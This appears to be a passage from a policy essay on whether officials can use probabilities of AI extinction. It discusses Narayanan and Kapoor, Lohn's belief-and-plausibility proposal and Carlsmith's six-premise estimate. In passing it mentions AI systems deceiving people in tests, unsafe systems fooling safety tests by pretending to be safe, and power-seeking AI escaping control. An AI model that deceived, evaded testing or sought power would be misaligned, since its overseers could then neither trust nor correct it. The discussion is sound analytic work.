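The principle is a stronger objection to bans and licences than to spending. Narayanan and Kapoor later drew that distinction in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where they contrasted licences for AI models with money for defences against AI risks. *AI as Normal Technology* also reported that many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 did so because they found the government's justification unconvincing.

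But people can also reasonably reject a risk that others impose on them. If a company publishes a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims never agreed to the danger, and nobody justified it to them. So the principle doesn't settle who has to prove their case. It does require officials to give reasons that people can examine, which a survey median doesn't provide.

### Three ways to reach a probability

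Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways in which a forecaster could convince a sceptic, and they think all three fail for AI extinction.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past cases. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, which is accurate enough for setting prices. This is harder for political events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so a forecaster asked whether Greece would leave had to choose between counting failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced changes of currency. For AI risk, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

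The forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers estimate how often a huge asteroid should hit from thousands of observed small impacts and the rate at which frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory covers AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and how governments respond to it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it would need as much as the human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help estimate whether people would lose control of such AI.

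That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They praise the 2022 tournament as the best exercise of its kind, but its answers varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said 0.12% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor found few quantitative models in the participants' explanations, which mostly contained the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

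The paper's account of the three methods is hard to fault, but it treats them as too separate. Judgement can combine a weak comparison with a partial theory to produce an estimate that is better than a guess, though much less reliable than an insurer's. Someone who has studied how AI systems behave in tests knows something relevant to whether people could lose control of them, but probably not enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

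### Can a track record expose someone who overstates rare risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials shouldn't accept an unexplained estimate just because it comes from whoever has forecast best in the past. One reason is that skill at forecasting elections doesn't carry over to forecasting alien landings. They also argue mathematically that a person could overstate every rare risk and still have an excellent record.

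The argument depends on how people score forecasts. The Brier score, which Friedman used to score officials, is based on the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for someone who was certain and right, and falls further below zero the less likely the forecaster thought the outcome was.

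| Forecast | Brier, event doesn't happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | −13.8 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

Rare events usually don't happen, so a person who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million loses almost no points under either scoring rule.

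Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who judge events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G is wrong about only one event in 100, and by less than a percentage point. They find that each must make around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score.

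These are rough orders of magnitude, and anyone can check them. On average F beats G by a tiny amount *d* per forecast, which is 0.000025 under the logarithmic rule and 0.00000033 under the Brier rule. Luck makes individual scores vary far more, with a variance *V* of about 0.25 and 0.039. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, *d* must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the gap between the two average scores. If F and G each judge *N* different events, that gives

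N = 1.645² × 2V ÷ d²

which is about 2 billion forecasts under the logarithmic rule and 2 trillion under the Brier rule, so Narayanan and Kapoor's logarithmic figure was about 20 times too low.

However, the test is needlessly hard because it gives F and G different events. F might do worse than G simply because more surprising things happened on F's list. If both judge the same events, they face the same outcomes, and their scores are identical for the 99 events in 100 that have a true probability above 1%. The formula then becomes N = 1.645² × v ÷ d², where *v* is the variance of the difference between their scores, about 0.000025 under the logarithmic rule and 0.0000000034 under the Brier rule.

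| Scoring rule | Forecasts needed, different events | Forecasts needed, same events |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 2 billion | about 110,000 |
| Brier | about 2 trillion | about 80,000 |

Among 110,000 events, about 1,100 have a true probability below 1%. Five or six of those will happen, while G's forecasts imply 11. The formula is only approximate with so few events. A more exact calculation raises both figures by about a quarter, but they stay near 100,000.

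No one person makes 100,000 forecasts, and even Friedman's officials made fewer in total. But a tester who suspects G can skip the events on which F and G agree. If every question concerned an event that F put below 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule, and a gross exaggeration would take fewer to detect. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of none happening.

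So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". Forecasters' ordinary records don't reveal it, because few tournaments ask hundreds of questions about rare events, but a test designed for the purpose could. That test would show only how a forecaster handles familiar kinds of rare events, such as dam failures, and someone could be excellent at those and still exaggerate the danger from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's simpler objection, that nobody has yet measured skill at forecasting this danger, is stronger than their argument about the trillion forecasts.

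### Why the estimates may run high

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect these estimates to be exaggerated. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, so worried people may be more likely to take up forecasting. A bias shared by election forecasters would show after a few elections, but nothing will correct a shared bias about extinction.

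The paper also blames the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives an infinite penalty for saying 0% about something that then happens. It argues that this encourages unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. They get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, although they think 0.01% is far more likely to be right. But a finance ministry needs the 0.5% figure, because it accounts for the smaller chance that the danger is serious. It would mislead only someone who took it for the value the forecaster thinks most likely.

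Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a legislature, but an official who wants to know the size of the risk needs evidence on both sides, including the superforecasters' record of underestimating AI progress.

### The case for giving numbers anyway

People replied to the 2024 essay quickly. One reader pointed out that governments have to prioritise, and that any choice of priorities reflects a judgement about likelihood, even if the government says it doesn't know. For example, the £1 billion safety programme was worth funding if the risk was above 0.5%. A ministry that refuses both to estimate the risk and to fund the programme is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%.

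This reply is partly right. The ministry might also believe that the programme wouldn't work, in which case its refusal implies nothing about the risk. But officials can't avoid making some judgement, and an unwritten one is harder to challenge.

Narayanan and Kapoor find it hard to avoid numbers themselves. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They comment that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their own limit for optimism near 0.015%.

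Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that numbers expose reasoning in a way that words don't. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyber attack shut down the American power grid for a day, and gives such an attack a 1% chance. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, ten times the sceptic's stated estimate. A reader can find this mistake in the example only because Hickman wrote the figures down, and nobody could have noticed it if the sceptic had said "negligible" and "a bit more worried".

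Hickman also points to forecasts that changed as evidence arrived. On 28 January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December, 45% on the day Biden spoke and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. An official following these forecasts could have seen the danger growing. However, the forecasters had past wars and reports of troop movements to go on, so the case shows that numbers work for this kind of event, which AI extinction is not obviously an example of.

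Hickman's strongest point for officials is that the final probability matters less than the early signs that forecasters identify while estimating it. A group from the Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Hickman, has worked on a method for finding these signs. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build diagrams of linked questions, chosen because the answers would shift their estimates of AI risk most. The method produces a list of things to watch for, which an official can use without accepting anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

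The two sides are close on forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs or military spending. Narayanan and Kapoor support these forecasts because the events are not unique and a forecaster can build a record on them. They warn that a milestone can be precise but useless. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy.

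Another reader of the essay raised an objection to p(doom) that none of these replies resolves. To choose a policy, an official must know how much it would change the risk. For asteroids, forecasters can estimate a baseline risk without human action, then ask how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to satisfy customers, so nobody can say what the risk would be without any safety work.

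### Policies that suit a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises their book *AI Snake Oil* for asking policymakers to stay noncommittal, but in the essay they recommend policies that suit a range of possible estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible.

Another reader asked why the test ran in only one direction. The reader argued that when nobody knows the risk, a policy should also do good if the risk is high, and nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay partly answers this objection. They call for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the key assumptions behind those policies are wrong, and they sort proposals by how they would perform in two possible futures.

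| Measure | If AI develops like earlier technologies | If superintelligent AI could escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules, early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Encouraging open release | Helps, by spreading power and defences | May make it harder to control |
| Limiting open release | Harms, by concentrating power in a few companies | May help to contain it |

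An official doesn't need a probability for the measures in the first row, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" policies. People who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 25% can both vote for them. Participants in the 2022 tournament showed similar agreement about spending.

Open release is different, because neither encouraging it nor limiting it is robust by Narayanan and Kapoor's own test. They admit that the tension is "inescapable" and recommend that governments cautiously encourage open release for now and be ready to change course. That is sensible if AI is likely to develop like earlier technologies, so the advice still rests on a judgement of probability, though one without a figure. Changing course would also be harder than lifting a ban, because a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

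People who want precaution can use the "maximin" rule, which an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes as choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule also seems to need no probability, but it applies only when a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, so an official still has to decide whether the risk is trivial. Allowing and restricting open release also both have terrible worst cases, since a superintelligence could escape or a few companies or governments could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history.

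### Pricing a limit on open release

Estimates of the chance of extinction can help with the decision, but only when combined with another guess. Suppose limits on open release would cost the UK £20 billion in lost business and research. As before, the finance ministry pays up to £2 million to prevent a death, so losing all 69 million people counts as £138 trillion. The table shows how likely extinction must be before the limits are worth their cost. Every input except the population is invented.

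| What the ministry believes about the limits | Average share of the risk removed | Probability at which they pay |
|---|---|---|
| They remove a twentieth of the risk | 5% | 0.29% |
| 60% likely to remove a twentieth, 40% likely to add a twentieth | 1% | 1.4% |
| As likely to add a twentieth as to remove it | 0% | None |

If the limits are certain to work, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is barely enough to justify them. If there is a 40% chance that they backfire, 0.38% is too low, but the AI experts' 3% is still enough. If the ministry has no idea whether the limits help or harm, even Hinton's 20% is not enough.

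Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection in 2025, writing that it is uncertain whether AI policies would help or harm, and by how much. They think limits could raise the danger by leaving the world dependent on a few companies, with fewer outside researchers able to study the most capable models. An official who accepts even part of this should spend less time asking whether the risk is 1% or 5% and more time finding out whether the limits would work. But the table also shows that the probability still matters once the official has some view on that, because the difference between 0.38% and 3% could reverse the government's decision.

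### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Since then, both sides have argued more about what AI will be like than about whether anyone can put a probability on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor still list the 2024 essay among their foundational work in *At a glance*, a guide to their writing. In 2025 they called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, a "speculative" risk. They meant that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could settle it. They compared it with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question.

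Their comparison weakens the case against numbers, because the astronomers published the 2% before they knew the answer. Not knowing the answer is therefore not enough reason alone to withhold a figure, although AI forecasters, unlike the astronomers, have no theory to work from.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, rejected the idea that officials can treat speculative risks as a separate category and give them lower priority. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained why they thought it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

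By May 2026 the question of open release no longer depended on the risk of extinction. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson concluded that dangers such as cyber attacks and bioweapons meant AI was not a normal technology, and that governments might have to stop companies from selling products that were too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call a measure extraordinary if it is taken before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They also argue that limits on open release would gain governments little time, since openly released models are only months behind the best closed ones.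 They would rather governments fund better security for hospitals and power grids, and checks on synthetic DNA orders.

This is a better argument than the one from 2024 because an official can test it. If open models are three months behind closed ones, limits give defenders three months, and a government can ask what defenders would do with that time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that short restrictions may help, and they consider voluntary testing before release a mild intervention. Their case gets weaker if open models fall further behind or if defenders need only a few months to fix the worst weaknesses.

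In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called worries about existential threats "valid" and said he was glad people were researching them. He expects AI's effects to take decades, which would leave time for ordinary lawmaking. That is a forecast too, and much of his advice depends on it, so officials can reasonably ask how sure he is of it.

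Probabilities have stayed in public debate. On 3 October 2026, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* finds every published average of such estimates suspect, although its writer publishes personal probabilities of catastrophe. Some of the averages are more than ten times higher than others.

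In Congress, the numbers seem to matter less than who gives them. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Sanders cited Hinton when he renewed his call for action, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The report gives the 10% to 20% figure as background on Hinton, and quotes Sanders saying only that leading scientists are concerned. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted roughly this in 2024, when they wrote that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

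## The 2026 proposal to report belief and plausibility

Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to stop relying on probabilities of AI catastrophe. In a May 2026 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn suggests that officials keep asking for these probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

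In ordinary probability, the second answer follows from the first. But the evidence for and against a claim can both be weak, and Lohn wants experts to be able to tell officials when this happens.

### Three answers about one die

Lohn explains the idea with a die that has one face with a star, two blank faces and three hidden faces. Three similar questions about the next roll have different answers.

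| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? | 1/6 (17%) | One face out of six certainly has a star |
| How likely is a star? | 1/3 (33%) | One of the three visible faces has a star |
| How plausible is a star? | 4/6 (67%) | Only two faces are certainly blank |

Lohn calls the 1/6 the belief in a star and the 4/6 its plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against that outcome. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance. If the player could see all six faces, belief, probability and plausibility would be equal.

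"Belief" in this sense differs from a degree of belief. A player could give a star a probability of 33% but a belief of only 17%, because the 33% includes a guess that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Another player, who thought each hidden face equally likely to be a star or a blank, would give a probability of 42%.

### What 25% could mean

Lohn suggests recording an expert's view of AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). He calls this a confidence triplet and writes it [C, N, I]. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He gets a probability by leaving out the ignorance and calculating C ÷ (C + N), which is 1/3 for the die.

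Many triplets lead to the same probability. The worried participants in the 2023 forecasting study, whose median was 25%, could have meant any of these:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | What the expert would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | I know all I need to, and the rest is chance |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | I have almost no evidence either way |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | I have some evidence for it and none against |

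An official should respond very differently to the first two rows. More research would not help the expert in the first row, but it could change the second expert's estimate to almost any value. In the third row, the expert uses "probability" to mean what Lohn calls belief.

Lohn also shows that the worried group and the sceptics, whose median was 0.1%, could have the same belief in catastrophe. If the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], both would have a belief of 0.05%. They would disagree only about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe. This is mathematically possible, but Lohn expects that the groups' beliefs did differ, given the arguments each found persuasive.

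An adviser can work out a triplet from an expert's probability and plausibility. Suppose an expert gives a catastrophe a probability of 25% and a plausibility of 60%. The evidence against it (N) is then 40%. A probability of 25% means that the evidence for it (C) is a third of N, or about 13%, which leaves 47% for ignorance.

The formula is less reliable than it looks. It gives a probability of 100% for the third row of the table, and would give the same result for an expert with a tiny amount of evidence for a catastrophe and none against. In the second row, where evidence accounts for only four parts in a thousand, it gives a 25% chance. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give 49.9% from the same triplet.

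### Two witnesses and two experts

The brief is based on Dempster–Shafer theory. The statistician Arthur Dempster published the basis of the theory in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book. In *Two Theories of Probability* (1978), Shafer presented it as an alternative to the usual approach, in which a person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability.

Its standard example is a courtroom, for which Lohn uses characters from the board game Cluedo. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder. Her testimony supports an 80% belief in his guilt, but the other 20% isn't evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still be right. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, then accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, the witnesses can't both be reliable.

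| Mrs Peacock | Miss Scarlett | Chance | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% | Impossible |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% | Mustard did it |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.2 × 0.75 = 15% | Plum did it |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% | Nothing |

The 60% is the conflict, and analysts disagree about what to do with it. Dempster's rule discards the impossible case and scales up the other three until they total 100%, which gives 50% belief that Mustard is guilty, 37.5% belief that Plum is, and 12.5% ignorance. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief in Mustard's guilt stays at 20% and ignorance rises to 65%.

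Lohn combines AI experts' estimates in the same way. In one of his invented examples, two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and an analyst considers each expert 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies each expert's probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 70% to ignorance. Expert A's triplet becomes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and expert B's becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The analyst then multiplies every part of A's triplet by every part of B's.

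| | B: catastrophe 0.06 | B: none 0.24 | B: ignorance 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe 0.045** | 0.0027, catastrophe | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0315, catastrophe |
| **A: none 0.255** | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0612, none | 0.1785, none |
| **A: ignorance 0.7** | 0.0420, catastrophe | 0.1680, none | 0.4900, ignorance |

Where one expert is ignorant, the other's evidence stands. The three cells for catastrophe add up to 0.0762, the three for no catastrophe to 0.4077, and the two for conflict to 0.0261. Dempster's rule divides everything except the conflict by 1 − 0.0261, so the belief in catastrophe is

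0.0762 ÷ 0.9739 ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%.

The plausibility also includes the ignorance, so it is (0.0762 + 0.49) ÷ 0.9739, or 58%. Yager's rule gives almost the same belief and plausibility, 7.6% and 59%, because the experts hardly conflict.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst interprets the part of each answer that the expert didn't assign to catastrophe. Lohn works through three interpretations with the same two experts.

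| How the analyst treats the other 85% and 80% | Dempster's rule: belief, plausibility | Yager's rule: belief, plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | 32%, 100% | 32%, 100% |
| As evidence against catastrophe | 4.2%, 4.2% | 3%, 32% |
| As evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | 7.8%, 58% | 7.6%, 59% |

A minister could therefore be told that the belief is anywhere from 3% to 32%, even though the two experts nearly agree. This supports asking Lohn's two questions, since an analyst who asked the experts about the evidence against a catastrophe wouldn't have to guess at it. The 30% would still be a guess. A record of Mrs Peacock's past testimony might establish her reliability, but nobody has a comparable record for predictions of AI catastrophe.

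Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, so they treat agreement as additional evidence. If two experts give catastrophe 15% and 20% and assign all the remaining probability to no catastrophe, their combined estimate is 4.2%, lower than either. If ten such experts each said 10%, Dempster's rule would put the chance at about one in 3.5 billion. Experts on AI read the same papers and listen to each other, so treating their evidence as independent would be a serious mistake.

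When experts draw on shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of their triplets and rescales the results to add up to one. Pooling the two 30%-reliable experts' triplets this way gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between their separate views. An official who receives a combined belief should ask which method produced it.

### Zadeh's doctors and Pearl's sandwich

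The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has a brain tumour and gives meningitis a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives meningitis 1%. Meningitis is the only diagnosis that neither doctor rules out, so Dempster's rule discards everything else as conflict and makes meningitis certain, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

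Two advisers on AI could produce the same result. Suppose one is 99% sure that people will keep control of AI, the other is 99% sure of a sudden takeover, and each gives 1% to a slow loss of control. The rule would then assign 100% to a slow loss of control. Yager's rule would instead assign 99.99% to ignorance, which is safer but wouldn't help a minister much.

The problem in the doctors example comes mostly from treating each doctor as completely reliable. If each has a 10% chance of being unreliable, Dempster's rule gives about 47% each to tumour and concussion and only 1% to meningitis. Multiplying the doctors' probabilities in the ordinary way also makes meningitis certain, so abandoning the theory wouldn't solve the problem. Lohn nevertheless calls the "strange and varied outcomes" of the different rules an important shortcoming.

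In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation, makes a deeper objection. He argues that belief measures the chance that the evidence proves a claim, when a decision maker usually wants the chance that the claim is true. In his example, Mary has made a sandwich with either ham or turkey, and Peter will toss a fair coin to guess which. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50% whatever is in the sandwich, but his belief in winning is zero, because neither heads nor tails proves that he has won. If he learns the filling, whether it is ham or turkey, his belief jumps to 50%, because one side of the coin would now prove that he has won.

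Someone who decided by belief would therefore pay to learn the filling, although neither answer could change the odds. Similarly, a minister who waited for the belief in an AI catastrophe to reach some threshold could pay for a study that would raise the belief whatever it found.

Lohn quotes Pearl as a critic who concedes that belief functions, the theory's name for these measures, "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Pearl immediately qualifies this, arguing that the available methods can't use this richness to support decisions and that simpler methods built on ordinary probability compete with them. A later reply, *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, accepts that Pearl's argument holds under his assumptions but questions whether those assumptions are always needed.

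Pearl did think the theory might help with interpreting what people say. Someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" expects the listener to become more confident in the claim, not to conclude that it is 80% likely to be false. An expert who tells a minister that she is "20% sure" of a catastrophe may also be reporting some evidence for it, without implying anything about the other 80%.

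### Ranges of ordinary probability

Ordinary probability can also show ignorance if the adviser gives a range. For the die, "between 17% and 67%" carries the same information as the belief and plausibility, in terms officials already know.

Ranges can also express some kinds of ignorance that belief functions can't. Pearl gives an example with three possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, where all anyone knows is that none has more than a 50% chance. A belief function would have to give each outcome a belief of zero and a plausibility of 50%. Each pair of outcomes would then need 50% of the evidence to support it without favoring either outcome. The three pairs would need 150% in total, but the evidence can't add up to more than 100%. Giving each outcome a range of 0–50% avoids this problem.

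The two methods can also give different answers after new information arrives. Pearl uses a puzzle in which one of three prisoners is guilty, each with a one in three chance. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. Depending on his habits, the first prisoner's chance of being guilty is now anywhere from 0% to 50%. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 50% each, which no longer reflects the uncertainty about the jailer's habits, although nobody has learned anything about them.

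Pearl acknowledges that ranges often become so wide that the reader learns very little from them. But an adviser may not need to narrow them. *high level overview on how to go about estimating p doom*, an online post, recommends first finding the probabilities at which a decision would change. The £1 billion safety programme was worth funding if the probability was above 0.5%, so a range of 1–15% is enough to justify funding it. If the range were 0.1–10%, more evidence could change the decision.

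Lohn distinguishes belief and plausibility from a range, warning that they may not mark the lowest and highest probabilities when evidence conflicts. For the experts who gave 15% and 20%, one version of Dempster's rule gave 4.2%, which is below both estimates.

The theory may handle dangers that nobody has thought of better than probability does. Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, argues that an extended version can express a person's fear of events they can't yet imagine, whereas probability has to be divided among the possibilities they have in mind. A forecaster can add a "something else" category, but has little basis for deciding how much probability to give it.

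### Whether two numbers are easier to understand

Lohn argues that officials will pick up belief and plausibility easily because they already use the words, but his brief reports no test of this on readers. In an experiment on conflicting legal evidence, *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory* reports that most participants kept supporting the suspects whom the evidence implicated, while a minority withdrew their support and became indecisive. That split resembles the difference between Dempster's rule and Yager's, so two officials might instinctively combine the same two experts' judgments differently. But the participants judged the evidence themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether an official would understand belief and plausibility reported by someone else.

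Studies of officials give reasons to doubt the proposal. Readers of the Pentagon's 1976 reports had little use for the extra letter that rated the sources. Few policymakers at the Paris climate conference gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so many might struggle with three numbers that must add up to one.

The familiar words could also mislead. An official who hears that a catastrophe has a "plausibility of 99.7%" may think it is nearly certain, when the expert means that there is almost no evidence against it. Any danger that nobody has studied would score close to 100%. Lohn expects that such "alarmingly large" numbers may prompt more aggressive policy, and he treats this as an argument for his method. But a high plausibility seems a poor reason to act, because it would justify action against every unexamined danger.

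Reporting both numbers also wouldn't always help the official choose. If the belief were 0.1% and the plausibility 99.7%, the finance ministry's 0.5% threshold would lie between them. The minister would learn that research is worth paying for, but not whether to fund the safety programme in the meantime.

Lohn's two questions are more useful than his numbers, because an adviser can answer them in ordinary words. He mentions a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That is strong evidence about the simulations, but experts still don't know how far leaders would defer to an AI model in a real crisis. An adviser who had to describe the evidence on both sides would have to explain this, and could combine it with a range. With invented figures, the answer might be:

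> I put the chance of losing control of an AI system by 2040 at about 5%, though a careful person could defend anything from 0.5% to 20%. The main evidence for this risk is that AI systems have deceived people in tests, and the main evidence against it is that we know of no system that people have been unable to shut down. Neither is much of a guide to systems far more capable than today's.

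## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and the use of conditions

An adviser can make a figure such as 5% more useful by listing the events that would have to happen first and giving a probability for each. The minister can then look for the ones a government could prevent. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made such a list while working at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), he splits the danger into six premises and multiplies their probabilities. When he first made the report public, in April 2021, the result was about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070.

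### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some task that brings power, such as hacking, scientific research or political persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans succeed. In the table, an "unsafe" system is one that, once in use, would seek power in ways its makers did not intend.

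| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Chance of getting this far | Chance of catastrophe once this is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 8% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 10% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| 4. Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 38% |
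| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Each probability in the second column assumes that the earlier premises are true, which is why Carlsmith can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The last column multiplies the probabilities of only the remaining premises, which gives the chance of catastrophe if the earlier ones have come true. For example, if unsafe AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith's figures would imply a 38% chance of catastrophe.

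Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. He allows a 20% chance that the second premise is false because collections of specialised tools that don't plan might do most of the work people want from AI. He finds the third premise harder to judge. Developers might train most power-seeking out of their systems, and tests should catch many of the remaining problems, unless a system fools them by pretending to be safe. He expects smaller accidents to give some warning before the fourth premise comes true, but he also expects the least careful companies to use risky systems and put pressure on the rest to follow. The fifth is far from certain because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still a long way from humanity losing its power.

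Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he put low and high values into all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He still preferred numbers to a phrase such as "significant risk", because they make it easier for people to see where they disagree.

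In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without revising the six figures in the report. He could have doubled the third premise to 80%, which would mean he had lost confidence in making AI safe. He could also have raised the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, which gives 10.4% and would mean he was a little more worried about everything. An official deciding how to respond would need to know which explanation was right.

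### Where a safety law would act

Suppose a minister is considering a law that makes developers pass independent tests before release, report accidents and pay for the damage their systems cause. The law would not affect the sixth premise, or the first, since it doesn't stop anyone from learning how to build such systems. Carlsmith mentions regulation and liability as reasons companies might hold back an unsafe system, which bears on the third premise. Under the fourth, he lists regulation among the pressures to avoid large failures. He also expects serious incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, which could stop the damage from reaching the scale described in the fifth.

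The reductions below are invented for the example.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Unsafe systems are easier to build and look attractive | 40% | 30% |
| 4. Some do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% |
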